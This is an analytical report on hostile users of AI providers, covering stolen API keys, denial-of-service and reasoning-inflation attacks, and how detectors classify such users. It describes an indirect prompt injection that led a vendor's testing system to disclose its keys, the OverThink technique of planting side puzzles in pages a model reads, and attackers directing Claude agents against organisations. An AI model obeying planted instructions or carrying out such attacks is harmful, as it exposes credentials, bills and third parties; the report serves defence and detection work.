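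The most ambitious of these groups, GTG-50020, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. It used indirect prompt injection to steal credentials, planting instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system read. The system then disclosed the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The attackers automatically switched from their own keys to the vendor's and continued attacking the vendor and others. They used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in about four days. Their stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which Anthropic says they never got. Anthropic also says that in all these cases the thieves took keys from customers' systems and did not break into its own.

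Google has reported the largest bills for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Individual victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day and as much as $1 million in total before the thieves lost access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Some thieves specialise in breaking in and supply "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it.

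Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one thief who supplied a mixer made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. If the whole bill came from those requests, each cost about $2, far more than a short chat would. In several other incidents, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on, so even a company that has never used a language model can receive a large bill for one.

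### Where keys leak

Developers leave keys in public code, mobile apps, websites and packaged software. Malware steals them from employees' computers, and intruders take them from companies that store customers' keys. In a 2025 test by Entro Labs, researchers published working Amazon keys. Strangers began probing them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine at the fastest, according to GBHackers (2025). Lee gives nine minutes as the time to first use in Operation Bizarre Bazaar, but that figure seems to come from the Entro Labs test.

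Most keys that leak publicly soon stop working. Fishbein and a colleague found 647 AI keys in files that people had submitted for malware checks. About 99.5 percent no longer worked, and the three that did came from recent submissions. Fishbein infers that providers search the same files and cancel any of their keys they find. That is plausible, but many of the files were old, and owners also replace keys for other reasons. A provider can't find a key this way if an intruder took it from a company's private systems, which may explain why one key worked for the ShinyHunters affiliates for three weeks.

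### Why thieves want a key

A thief can sell a stolen key, run a model at the owner's expense, or make their own activity look like the owner's. Jamie Collier of Google told journalists that criminals will pay for a company's AI account but not much for a private person's, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. The mixer behind the $1 million bill charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google thinks the mixer could make a profit only with stolen keys.

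Free computation matters most to attackers who run agents, since an attack that lasts for days can use a great many tokens. A thief has no reason to limit token use the way the account's owner normally would.

The stolen key also gives the thief cover because the provider's records and the payment trail lead to the key's owner. If the thief uses Claude to break into a hospital, the account that Anthropic finds may belong to a software company with no connection to the attack, and banning the account would hurt that company. But the thief can lose this cover by behaving differently enough from the owner.

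### A change within one account

To find a stolen key, a provider has to compare an account's current activity with its past activity, rather than with other accounts as it would when looking for bot farms. Possible signs of theft include sudden requests from a new country, a switch to different models, new activity at night and questions about subjects the owner has never raised. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* adds "impossible travel", where an account is used from places that make no sense for the business.

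A thief who has a whole cloud account, rather than just a key, leaves more signs. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* describes an April 2026 break-in in which the intruder set up new software in the victim's account and asked for a higher limit on powerful hardware. Cloud companies may be able to notice such requests before the customer does.

Some credential thefts are obvious from the volume of requests. In May 2026, a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests through a stolen cloud identity in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the service slowed them down. Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that many seemed to come from a reseller's customers. But Crystal Morin of Sysdig warns in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that a thief who uses few tokens may go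 unnoticed. In that case, the subject of the requests is probably a better sign than the volume. For example, questions about weaknesses in network equipment would be suspicious from a hotel chain that had only translated guest reviews before.

### A bill that rises twentyfold

Suppose a travel company uses a model to answer customers' emails. It spends $200 on an average day, with a standard deviation of $40, and one Tuesday the bill is $4,000. The size of the change, measured in standard deviations, is

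z = (4,000 − 200) / 40 = 95

Ordinary variation can't explain a change this large, but several innocent causes could. The table lists the usual signs of each, and the signs that would suggest theft.

| Explanation | What else the provider would probably find |
|---|---|
| Product launch | Familiar servers and subjects, with growth that follows customers' waking hours |
| Programming fault | Nearly the same request, repeated from a familiar server |
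| Large one-off job, such as sorting ten years of emails | One kind of task, which stops when the work is finished |
| Switch to a more expensive model | About as many requests as before, at a higher price |
| New office or contractor | A new location, but related work at plausible hours |
| Theft for resale | New locations, several models and many unrelated subjects, at all hours |

Several innocent changes can also happen at once. If the travel company launches a trip-planning app in Japan and hires a local developer to run it, the provider will see a new location, new hours, a new model and new subjects. The simplest way to find out what happened is to ask the customer. The owner of a stolen key wants the theft to stop, and so has good reason to answer honestly, unlike a distiller or a fraudster. The provider should use contact details that it had before the change, in case the thief now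 controls the account. It could also limit spending to $1,000 a day until someone replies, though this might interrupt a genuine launch.

Now suppose the thief spreads the extra $3,800 over 50 companies of the same size. Each company's bill rises by $76, or 1.9 standard deviations. If daily bills follow a normal distribution, an honest customer's bill would exceed that level about one day in 35, so an alert set there would give each honest customer about one false alarm a month.

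If a detector compares spending with a seven-day average, as Lee's does, a thief who spends $4,000 every day will raise the average to $4,000 within a week and no longer stand out. The ShinyHunters affiliates used their key for about three weeks. A provider could avoid this problem by also comparing current use with the account's use several months earlier.

### Who pays for stolen use

The account owner is usually liable at first. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts, even if they didn't authorise it, unless Amazon caused it by breaching the agreement. Refunds are then largely up to the company. They are probably more common than the public evidence suggests, because much of it comes from customers who are still disputing a bill, and those who get their money back have less reason to complain online.

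In July 2026, a small Polish taxi dispatch company posted *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* on Google's developer forum. It reported 1,041,183 requests in 90 minutes, about a third of which failed, and almost no traffic before or after. At that rate, a full day would have cost about $223,000, nearly five times Brucato's worst case from 2024. By the company's account, which is only one side of the dispute, Google's trust and safety staff flagged the project, but a billing review of the same traffic found "no evidence of abuse".

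Spending limits don't always protect customers. In May, several Google Cloud customers who normally paid small monthly bills reported charges of tens of thousands of dollars. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026) says automated systems had raised some customers' limits to as much as $100,000 despite the budget caps those customers had set. A budget alert might not have helped either, because thousands of dollars in charges can build up in the minutes before anyone reads it.

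American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so banks have a strong reason to detect fraud quickly. API keys carry no comparable limit. Refunding every theft would give customers less reason to look after their keys, but if providers refunded none, they would collect revenue from stolen use and have less reason to stop it. It seems fair for customers to pay up to a limit they choose and for the provider to cover anything above it, because only the provider can cut off requests at that limit.

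A refund doesn't cover all of the victim's losses. Brucato points out that a thief who uses up an account's allowance also prevents the owner from using the model. An intruder with cloud credentials may also have read customers' data. ITWeb reports that a company in South Africa with reasonable grounds to believe this has happened must tell the regulator and the people affected.

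## Denial of service and runaway consumption

Denial of service is use meant to exhaust a service's capacity or its owner's budget. The owner may be the model's provider or a customer, such as a shop that runs a chatbot on the provider's model and pays for every answer. Someone who steals an API key can also leave the key's owner with a large bill, but this isn't denial of service, because the thief wants the model's answers and the bill is a side effect.

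### Why some requests cost far more than others

The amount of computation a language model uses depends on the request, whereas an ordinary web page takes about the same amount for every visitor. A long document takes more computation to process than a short question. The model writes its reasoning and answer one token at a time, and nobody knows beforehand exactly how long they will be. Tool calls add more computation because an agent usually processes the whole conversation again after each result.

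Two requests of the same length can therefore differ enormously in cost. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, since revised) lists GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive reasoning models, at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 100-token puzzle can cost far more to answer than a 100-token request for a short definition.

| | Definition | Puzzle |
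|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 tokens, $0.006 | 100 tokens, $0.006 |
| Output, including reasoning | 200 tokens, $0.054 | 22,200 tokens, $5.994 |
| Total | $0.06 | $6.00 |

The puzzle costs 100 times as much. The token count is realistic, since Kumar and colleagues found that three older models averaged about 21,000 reasoning tokens on a sudoku. The same models used only about 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so how hard a problem is for a person is a poor guide to how much it costs to run.

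Attacking a provider with $6 requests is expensive for an API customer, who has to pay for them. The attack is much more attractive when someone else pays. Many chat services, for example, are free or charge a fixed monthly fee, so extra reasoning costs the user nothing.

### Floods of traffic

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack sends so much traffic from so many machines that the victim's computers can't respond to anyone else. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, and the same tools work against an airport's website.

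ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had intermittent outages from November 7, 2023, and a major one the next day. The first explanation was exceptionally high demand, according to *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack* (2023), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. OpenAI then reported "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" (quoted in Kovacs). A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram, saying it targeted OpenAI because the company was American and had allegedly cooperated with Israel.

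In October 2024, a US court unsealed charges against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer. Prosecutors accused them of running the group and carrying out 35,000 attacks in a year, and named ChatGPT among the victims (CBS News, *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang*). The brothers had been in custody since March 2024, when the government also seized the group's servers (Krebs on Security, 2024). The charges include an attack on a Los Angeles hospital that temporarily diverted emergency patients (*Indictment USA v. Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer*, 2024).

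A group that sells attacks has a commercial reason to claim outages it didn't cause, so the Telegram post alone was weak evidence. The prosecutors' account makes the claim more credible, though that account is still an allegation.

A denial-of-service attack fits awkwardly among types of user because the machines sending the flood may never sign in. If they don't, there is no session for Lee's detector to label. Network engineers can filter such traffic before it reaches the model. A flood sent through the API with working keys would appear in the log.

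### Requests that provoke long computation

An attacker who understands models can do damage with much less traffic. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make a model do disproportionate work on an input of ordinary size. These attacks often stay within the limits on request rate and size that stop a flood.

If a fraction f of requests each cost m times the normal amount, the total work compared with normal is

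work = 1 + f(m − 1)

If f is 1 percent and m is 100, as in the puzzle example, total work almost doubles. A service that normally uses 40 percent of its capacity would slow down a little at most, while one that uses 60 percent would fall further and further behind. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that whether a system fails depends on the multiplier, but also on the system's spare capacity and existing time limits, whether delays accumulate, and what the system does when an answer is late.

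Attacks that make a model do excess work are older than chatbots. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to maximise a model's work. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports that these raised energy use and response time by up to 6,000 times in real translation services. Later attacks tried to keep a chatbot from ending its answer, but a user can see when an answer is far too long. An attack that lengthens the model's hidden reasoning instead is harder to see.

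Kumar and colleagues tested an attack on nine reasoning models. It uses indirect prompt injection to plant a time-consuming side problem in a page the model will read. The model works on the problem in its reasoning and still answers the user's question, usually correctly. On one set of reading questions, the number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's o1 rose from about 160 to 7,440, a 46-fold increase. On another set, the increase was 13-fold.

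The attack added a similar number of tokens per question in both cases, about 7,300 in the 46-fold case and 6,600 in the 13-fold case. The ratios differ mainly because the model normally needed less reasoning for the first set of questions. The study measured tokens, not response time, but response time generally rises with the number of tokens. For coding agents, the largest increase in reasoning was 12.7-fold for OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model and 2.8-fold for Claude Code.

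Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. Under the same attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1,700 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5, which has a higher price per token, used 3,900.

Three commercial or open-source filters for prompt injection did not flag the attack, probably because the side problems contain nothing forbidden. Having another model remove irrelevant text worked against a version tailored to the page, but roughly halved the share of correct answers. Paraphrasing, which rewrites outside text before the model reads it, seems to work better than Kumar and colleagues suggest when they describe the common defences as largely ineffective. It cut reasoning to half the normal amount under the generic attack and to 1.5 times normal under the tailored one. Accuracy was 50 and 40 percent respectively, compared with 60 percent without an attack.

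They also propose monitoring the reasoning for unrelated work, and setting the amount of reasoning in advance from the user's question alone, so that a planted page can't raise it. Setting the amount in advance resembles the "work budget" recommended by Gu and colleagues, which limits the work entering a compute-heavy stage rather than the results leaving it. Shortening the visible answer, for example, saves little if the model has already reasoned for 20,000 tokens. But any such limit will sometimes cut off a customer with a hard problem, who may then pay for an incomplete answer.

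It isn't clear how much of this research criminals could use. *CODE* (2026) judges that earlier attacks on reasoning models either need too much access to be practical or have limited impact, though it is also presenting a new attack of its own. *Chatter Attack* (2026) suggests, as a hypothetical scenario, that a provider's business rivals might use such methods. The subject has also received little attention. Iyer and colleagues found attacks that disrupt service in 49 of the 932 papers they reviewed, and none of the six benchmarks they checked tests for them.

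### Denial of wallet

Cloud services can add computers automatically as demand rises, so an attack that would once have crashed a service may now only make it expensive to run. OWASP calls this "denial of wallet". Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that OWASP's 2025 list widened an older entry on denial of service to include it.

Suppose a shop runs its public chatbot on GPT-5.5 Pro, and a visitor sends it one puzzle a minute, each costing the shop $6 to answer. After a day the shop owes $8,640, even though the visitor has sent messages more slowly than most customers do. On a model that costs a hundredth as much, the bill would be about $86, so the choice of model affects the shop's bill more than the visitor's speed does.

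OWASP recommends limits on input size, quotas for each user, and time limits on operations that use a lot of computing power. A limit on input size wouldn't help the shop, because the puzzles are short, but a time limit on each answer would. The shop could also cap its spending at $500 a day, which would protect its budget but turn denial of wallet back into denial of service. The visitor would reach the cap in under an hour and a half, and no customer could then use the chatbot until the next day.

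The provider's log attributes all these requests to the shop's account, so suspending it would finish the attacker's work.

OWASP's entry illustrates denial of wallet with an invented scenario. Only one of its ten references reports an actual denial-of-service incident, at Sourcegraph, which makes programming tools. The best-documented large bills of 2026 came from stolen keys, so they don't show how often attackers set out to ruin a victim financially.

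### What an attack looks like in the logs

The denial-of-service session in Lee's sample contains 382 requests sent in about three minutes. Its questions have less than a tenth of the structural variety of the benign session's. Lee assumes that a provider identifies such sessions in under a day, far sooner than it identifies distillation, and again treats the account as malicious from its first session. Quick discovery is plausible because engineers notice when a service is overloaded, but they can notice this before they know the cause, as the first explanation for ChatGPT's outage shows.

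This profile covers only attacks by volume. An attacker who sends a few requests that each take a lot of compute could send them at the same pace as an ordinary person. The ratio of output to input, which Lee's detector also receives, would be a better sign if the output count includes hidden reasoning. In the example above, the ratio is 2 for the definition and 222 for the puzzle. But an ordinary user who regularly submits sudoku puzzles could produce the same ratio as an attacker.

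### Subscribers who never stop

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, starting in late August. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that some people were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7". One had used "tens of thousands" in model usage on a $200 plan. If that means at least $20,000 in one month, it was at least 100 times what the subscriber paid. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

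These subscribers don't belong in this class, though they could look very much like attackers. They wanted finished software, not an outage, and Anthropic called their uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable them. But their programs ran day and night, consumed far more than their fees covered, and may have slowed the service for others. Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic’s Claude* notes that Claude had technical problems in the preceding month and suggests heavy use as a possible cause.

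Anthropic also aimed the limits at people who shared accounts or resold access, whose traffic might be just as continuous. Many developers complained that Anthropic was punishing a larger group for the actions of a few, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. The complaint is fair if the few were resellers. But if a flat fee simply didn't cover the heaviest use, a limit is closer to a price change than a punishment.

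### An agent stuck in a loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test and goes to bed. The test can't pass because a file is missing, and the agent keeps trying small variations of the same repair. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, which the agent's software sends again in full. After n steps, the total input is

1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens

Fifty steps use about 1.3 million tokens, and 500 steps use about 125 million, almost 100 times as many. At GPT-5.5 Pro's input price, the cost rises from about $77 to $7,515, before any discount for cached input.

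The log would look much like the one from Lee's denial-of-service session, with short gaps between nearly identical requests and enormous consumption. But the programmer didn't intend any of this and has to pay for it. The bill is useful evidence of an accident, because few attackers would run one up in their own name. This evidence is weaker on a flat-fee subscription, where the loop costs its owner nothing extra. Asking the programmer would usually settle the matter, though the answer might not come until morning.

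The provider can temporarily limit an account before it knows the cause of the heavy use. The limit protects other customers equally well whether the cause is malice, ambition or an error such as a missing file, and a mistaken limit does much less harm than a mistaken ban. It should count tokens or computing time as well as requests, or it will miss a user who slowly sends puzzles that each take a lot of computation.

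Intent matters more when the provider decides what to do next. The programmer needs a message explaining the problem and may deserve a partial refund, while a heavy subscriber may want to buy more capacity. An attacker may open more accounts and stay below the limit on each one, in which case the provider has to find and block the accounts as a group.

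## Where the classes overlap

Some adversarial users fit several of Lee's eight classes, and a few fit none. The classes are therefore not a proper classification, in which every case falls into exactly one class.

A student who uses a VPN to reach a model from a blocked country deliberately breaks the provider's rules, but has no stolen key, fleet of accounts or harmful purpose. Anthropic banned two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, and none of the eight labels covers that reason. The detector in Lee's simulation also lacks a type for accounts that send innocent-looking cover traffic for an attacker, although the simulation counts them as adversarial.

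The larger problem is that the classes overlap. Lee describes a bot farm as coordinated fake-account infrastructure. Every distillation campaign in the simulation has at least five accounts working together under one operator, so each campaign could also count as a bot farm.

### Labels that sort by different questions

The overlaps arise because the labels don't all sort users by the same question.

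| Question | Classes that depend on it |
|---|---|
| How did the user get access? | Bot farm, credential abuse |
| How did they get the model to comply? | Jailbreak |
| What do they want? | Distillation, data extraction, denial of service |
| What harm follows? | Harmful use |
| How much does the model do by itself? | Agentic misuse |

One person can fit labels from different rows. Someone who accesses a model with a stolen key and jailbreaks it to write ransomware fits three classes at once. Labels from the same row are more often mutually exclusive. For example, an account is usually either fake or stolen, though a reseller may have both kinds in one pool.

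### Criticism of similar lists

Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, call the terms used in earlier surveys "often messy and inaccurate". For example, they object that surveys list prompt injection and jailbreaking side by side as two kinds of attack. They argue that prompt injection is a technique, which an attacker can use to achieve the objective of jailbreaking.

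Li and Fung's own scheme has a similar fault. Its four headings are attacks through the prompt, attacks during training, misuse by malicious actors, and risks from autonomous agents themselves. The first two are defined by when the attack happens and the third by the actor's intent, so a criminal who manipulates a prompt to get a phishing email belongs under both the first and the third.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injection and jailbreaking to find which categories describe how an attacker builds the text of an attack. Of 1,488 categories, 709 described only something else, such as the attacker's goal or the way the text reaches the model. Most of the schemes either sorted attacks by one of these other features or mixed several features.

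Both papers treat jailbreaking as a goal, but in a list of users it works better as a method. In a study of attacks, getting past the safeguard is the whole aim. Users, however, usually jailbreak a model as a step towards something else, such as writing a fake bank message. The exception is a hobbyist who only wants to see whether the trick works, for whom the jailbreak is the goal.

Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks only by how the text is constructed, and they let one attack have several labels. They applied their six classes to 13 publicly disclosed incidents, and none needed more than three labels. They acknowledge that many of these incidents depended mainly on how the text reached the model, which their scheme deliberately leaves out. Sorting by one criterion makes the categories clearer, but it can omit the most important fact about a case.

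### Three cases recoded

A provider could instead record separate answers to four questions: how the user got access, what method they used, what they wanted, and how much the model did by itself. The third question can cover both purpose and harm, because harmful use also depends on what the user wants. The table lists these answers for three cases from Anthropic's September report.

| Case | Access | Method | Purpose | Autonomy |
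|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's campaign | Two pools of fraudulent accounts | A fixed instruction that drew out hidden reasoning | Training its Qwen models, and other AI research | Low: software sent requests and Claude answered |
| Activist on stolen keys | Strangers' keys, used in rotation | Requests to find flaws and write attack tools | Exposing people linked to a political movement | High: agents attacked several targets for hours or days |
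| Reseller relay | One account shared by more than a dozen customers | Ordinary requests, at least for the grant | Presumably profit for the reseller, and a virology grant for one customer | Low: Claude drafted the text |

If Alibaba's case were given only one label, it would be distillation, and the case would go to the lawyers. That label doesn't cover the thousands of fake accounts, which are the platform integrity team's job, or the extraction technique, which would interest the people who work on jailbreaks. It also doesn't cover Alibaba's use of Claude to help build its systems for developing models and to research new model designs, neither of which was copying.

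"Agentic misuse" seems the best label for the activist, since Claude itself issued commands that reached the victims' systems. Under that label, the case would go to trust and safety, but the security team wouldn't learn about the owners of the stolen keys, who were paying for the attacks. The label "credential abuse" would cover the theft but leave out the break-ins at 14 organisations. Neither label accounts for the people whose names and political links the activist made searchable.

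The relay is the hardest to label. "Bot farm" fits the reseller fairly well, because the account's operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used. But a reader who saw only that label wouldn't know that somebody drafted a grant application for work with live viruses. "Harmful use" would draw attention to the grant, but it would also cast suspicion on more than a dozen unrelated customers, and perhaps on an innocent scientist. The grant was probably a small part of the tens of thousands of messages the customers exchanged with Claude in a few days.

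Four columns are enough to describe Alibaba and the activist, but not the relay, because its account has no single purpose to record. The provider would have to label each conversation separately, and it may not be able to tell where one customer's requests end and another's begin.

### Rules for choosing one label

If a case can have only one label, the provider needs a rule for choosing it. One option is to label by purpose whenever the purpose is known, as Anthropic's report more or less does. It divides its cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Jailbreaks, fake accounts and stolen keys have no area of their own, so the activist appears under cyber operations and the relay under biological misuse.

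This rule suits a report written after months of investigation. On the first day, a provider may know that a key was stolen but not what the thief wants. Marchal and colleagues, who recorded the goals of misuse separately from the tactics, called their reading of people's motives an "educated guess" even with press reports to work from. A provider using this rule would need to fall back on the access labels until it learned more.

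Another option is to choose the label that calls for the fastest response. The provider would first label Alibaba's case a bot farm, because the accounts were sending millions of requests a day, and then distillation once it had banned them. This rule is practical, but it makes the label depend on when somebody reads the file. It also doesn't settle the activist's case, because the owners of the keys and the organisations under attack both needed help at once. The provider would have to rank the classes in advance and keep earlier labels when adding new ones.

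Lee's detector chooses by probability. It gives each session nine probabilities, one for benign and one for each adversarial class, which add up to 1. Each class also has a threshold. When several classes pass their thresholds, Lee tries different ways of picking the winner, including the largest margin over the threshold and the largest ratio to it:

margin = p − t

ratio = p / t

where p is the probability of a class and t is its threshold. Suppose a copier is using jailbreaking methods to extract hidden reasoning, and the detector has already ruled out benign use. The probabilities and thresholds here are invented.

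| Class | Probability | Threshold | Margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Jailbreak | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.0 |

The session is classed as distillation and goes to the lawyers under the margin rule, but is classed as a jailbreak and goes to trust and safety under the ratio rule. Lee considers the ratio fairer to rare classes, whose thresholds are low, which is a sensible statistical reason to use it. But neither rule accounts for which team could do more about the case or which mistake would be worse.

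Making the probabilities add up to 1 also means that if a session is both distillation and a jailbreak, the detector can't give each a probability of 0.9. More evidence for one lowers the probability of the other, even though both labels are correct.

### Several labels for one case

A detector could avoid this competition by estimating each class separately, as eight yes-or-no questions. This would allow 256 combinations instead of nine answers. Most would probably never occur, and the common ones might deserve names. Marchal and colleagues similarly looked for recurring combinations of goals, tactics and targets, which they called strategies. In their scheme, inventing online personas and producing content in bulk are separate tactics, and people who run influence operations often combine them to create a botnet.

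Alongside their grid of targets and techniques, Iyer and colleagues keep a list for browsing that groups attacks by how researchers study and publish them. For instance, a program that searches for jailbreaks appears in the list as a way of generating attacks, but its place in the grid depends on what the resulting text does. The two classifications can differ without either being wrong. Iyer and colleagues also acknowledge that the grid could be divided in other ways.

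More questions give people more chances to disagree. When two people independently classified 115 of these attacks, they chose the same cell of the grid 86 percent of the time. In a separate check of 200 attacks, a second language model agreed with the first about the target in 94.5 percent of cases, but about the whole cell in only 80.5 percent. Most of the disagreements were about technique. If two analysts agreed 90 percent of the time on each of four questions, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would agree on all four answers only about 66 percent of the time:

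0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

When a case has several labels, two analysts can disagree about how autonomous an agent was without delaying the team that is cancelling a stolen key, as long as they agree about the key. With a single label, any disagreement could send the whole case to the wrong team.

### Campaigns and accounts that change roles

Lee's data set also labels accounts and campaigns separately. In most of the simulated campaigns, every account does the same thing, so the two labels match. The exception is the multi-surface type, which makes up 5 percent of campaigns and mixes jailbreaking, distillation, agentic misuse and cover traffic. Lee reserves it for operators as sophisticated as a state, who vary their attacks to frustrate pattern-based detection.

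The label "multi-surface" means that a campaign combines several types, but it doesn't specify which. Read literally, it would also cover far more than Lee intends. For example, Alibaba's campaign combined fake accounts, extraction techniques and distillation, and the activist combined stolen keys with attacking agents. If every such case went to the threat intelligence team, that team would receive much of the other four teams' work.

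The simulation also has no separate campaign type for agentic misuse, so attacking agents seem to appear only within these state-level operations. In reality, the activist and the extortionist who used Claude Code each worked alone.

Lee gives each account one permanent role, which leaves out much of what happened in the documented cases. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key both for break-ins and for their stolen-card shop. The group that attacked AI vendors continued its attack after switching to a victim's keys, which turned an honest customer's account adversarial.

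Accounts can also serve several campaigns at once, as Alibaba's did when they carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider would therefore need to record which campaigns used an account and when, so that it can list a shared account under each campaign and avoid attributing a stolen key's earlier use to the campaign that stole it. Anthropic already tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them, not just ban them one at a time.

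### The case for keeping a flat list

Classes of adversarial users can be useful even when they overlap, as hospital departments are. Departments for children, emergencies, hearts and surgery sort patients by age, urgency, organ and treatment, so a child who needs urgent heart surgery fits all four. The departments are still worth having because each has staff who know what to do, and they can refer patients to one another.

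The same defence works for part of Lee's list. Jailbreaking, harmful use and agentic misuse overlap constantly, but all three go to the trust and safety team. The extortionist's break-ins and ransom notes would reach that team under either label, though a finer distinction might help the team later.

A short list is also more likely to be used. Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy has 507 headings, and Damianakis and Psounis divide their six classes into 34 techniques and 131 examples of sub-techniques. That detail is useful for designing tests, but an analyst with hundreds of accounts to review would probably ignore most of it. OWASP's lists mix several questions but are still among the best-known guides in the field. The claim that analysts would be more likely to use Lee's list is only a prediction, though, since Lee has tested the list only in simulation.

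The overlaps that cause trouble involve more than one team. Alibaba's case belongs to both the lawyers and platform integrity, the activist's to both security and trust and safety, and the relay's to platform integrity and perhaps trust and safety. In all three cases, one of the overlapping labels describes how the user got access.

A small fix would be for the provider to remove bot farm and credential abuse from the list and record access in a separate field, with values such as own account, fake account, stolen key, relay and blocked region. Analysts would then classify each case by both use and access, and the activist's file would reach both teams. Cover traffic would be recorded as harmless use of a fake account, and the student with the VPN would fit the scheme. In the relay case, the conversation about the grant would still need a separate label.

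## How well a detector can tell the classes apart

Clearer labels help only if someone can assign them, and large providers use software for most of that work. Lee tested whether a program can sort simulated sessions into the original eight classes. The program separated honest from adversarial sessions almost perfectly, but it was much worse at identifying the specific class. Most of its alarms would also be false if adversaries were as rare as they may be in practice.

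### Why the data are simulated

To train a detector like this, a developer needs many correctly labelled sessions. Lee found no public data set of that kind. Public logs of model traffic exist, but without labels for hostile users. Providers have good reason not to publish confirmed cases, since doing so would reveal how much abuse had got through, might create legal problems, and would show adversaries which behaviour the provider can recognise. Such cases are also hard to collect. If one request in 10,000 is adversarial, finding 1,000 examples means checking about 10 million requests.

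Lee therefore built a structural causal model, a program that generates each value from its causes. For example, the number of tokens in a session depends partly on the number of requests. Each session also depends on the account's earlier sessions and on the state of the campaign it belongs to, plus random noise.

The simulator begins by drawing a type of campaign. Distillation is the most common at 30 percent, followed by harmful use at 20 percent and jailbreaking at 15 percent. It then draws an operator, such as a criminal organisation, a competitor or a government, and a sophistication score for that operator. Less sophisticated operators reuse more devices and network addresses across their accounts. As the campaign runs day by day, the imaginary provider limits or suspends some accounts, and capable operators shift the work to their remaining accounts. A distillation campaign ends when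 it has covered 80 percent of the subjects it wants or lost 70 percent of its accounts.

Lee set these numbers by hand, using published estimates and general knowledge of the field, and describes them as illustrative, so the 30 percent figure is not evidence of how common distillation is among real campaigns.

The table shows one simulated session of each kind from Lee's sample. A higher safety score means more dangerous-looking content.

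| Simulated session | Campaign phase | Requests | Average gap (seconds) | Variety of question structure | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | None | 6 | 22.7 | 0.214 | 0.001 |
| Distillation | Active | 28 | 3.8 | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| Data extraction | Active | 23 | 12.7 | 0.012 | 0.106 |
| Jailbreak | Cooling down | 5 | 30.1 | 0.693 | 0.028 |
| Harmful use | Active | 9 | 3.6 | 0.067 | 0.478 |
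| Agentic misuse | Probing | 18 | 3.7 | 0.382 | 0.040 |
| Bot farm | Active | 17 | 2.2 | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| Credential abuse | Exploitation | 26 | 8.4 | 0.747 | 0.079 |
| Denial of service | Active | 382 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.035 |

The denial-of-service session stands out for its number of requests, and the harmful-use session for its safety score. The credential-abuse session has the most varied questions, as might happen if many strangers shared one stolen key. The distillation and bot-farm sessions are very similar on all four measures.

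One session is weak evidence about a whole class, though. The jailbreak session comes from the end of its campaign, which may explain why it looks so harmless. The distillation session's variety is well below the 0.25 or so that Lee set as typical when comparing distillers with power users.

### Three grades of label

Lee gives every session three labels. The simulator assigns the true label when it creates the account, so this label is always right, but no real provider has it. The investigated label stands for an analyst's confirmed verdict. It is reliable but typically arrives 14 to 90 days after the session, and analysts confirm only a fraction of accounts. The operational label comes from actions by the provider's own systems, such as suspending an account, and can be late, missing or wrong.

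Suppose a competitor opens an account in March to copy the model. The true label is distillation from the first day. If an analyst confirms this in June, every session since March gets distillation as its investigated label. The operational label might be jailbreak, because the account triggered a safety rule, or benign, because nothing flagged it. Lee applies such errors to whole accounts, since a reviewer who decides an account is malicious wouldn't normally clear half its sessions.

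In the test data, 3.22 percent of sessions are truly adversarial, while the operational labels mark 1.47 percent and the investigated labels 0.70 percent. The investigated labels therefore cover only about a fifth of the adversarial sessions. (Lee also writes that fewer than one session in 60 is adversarial whichever label is used, but 3.22 percent is about one in 31.)

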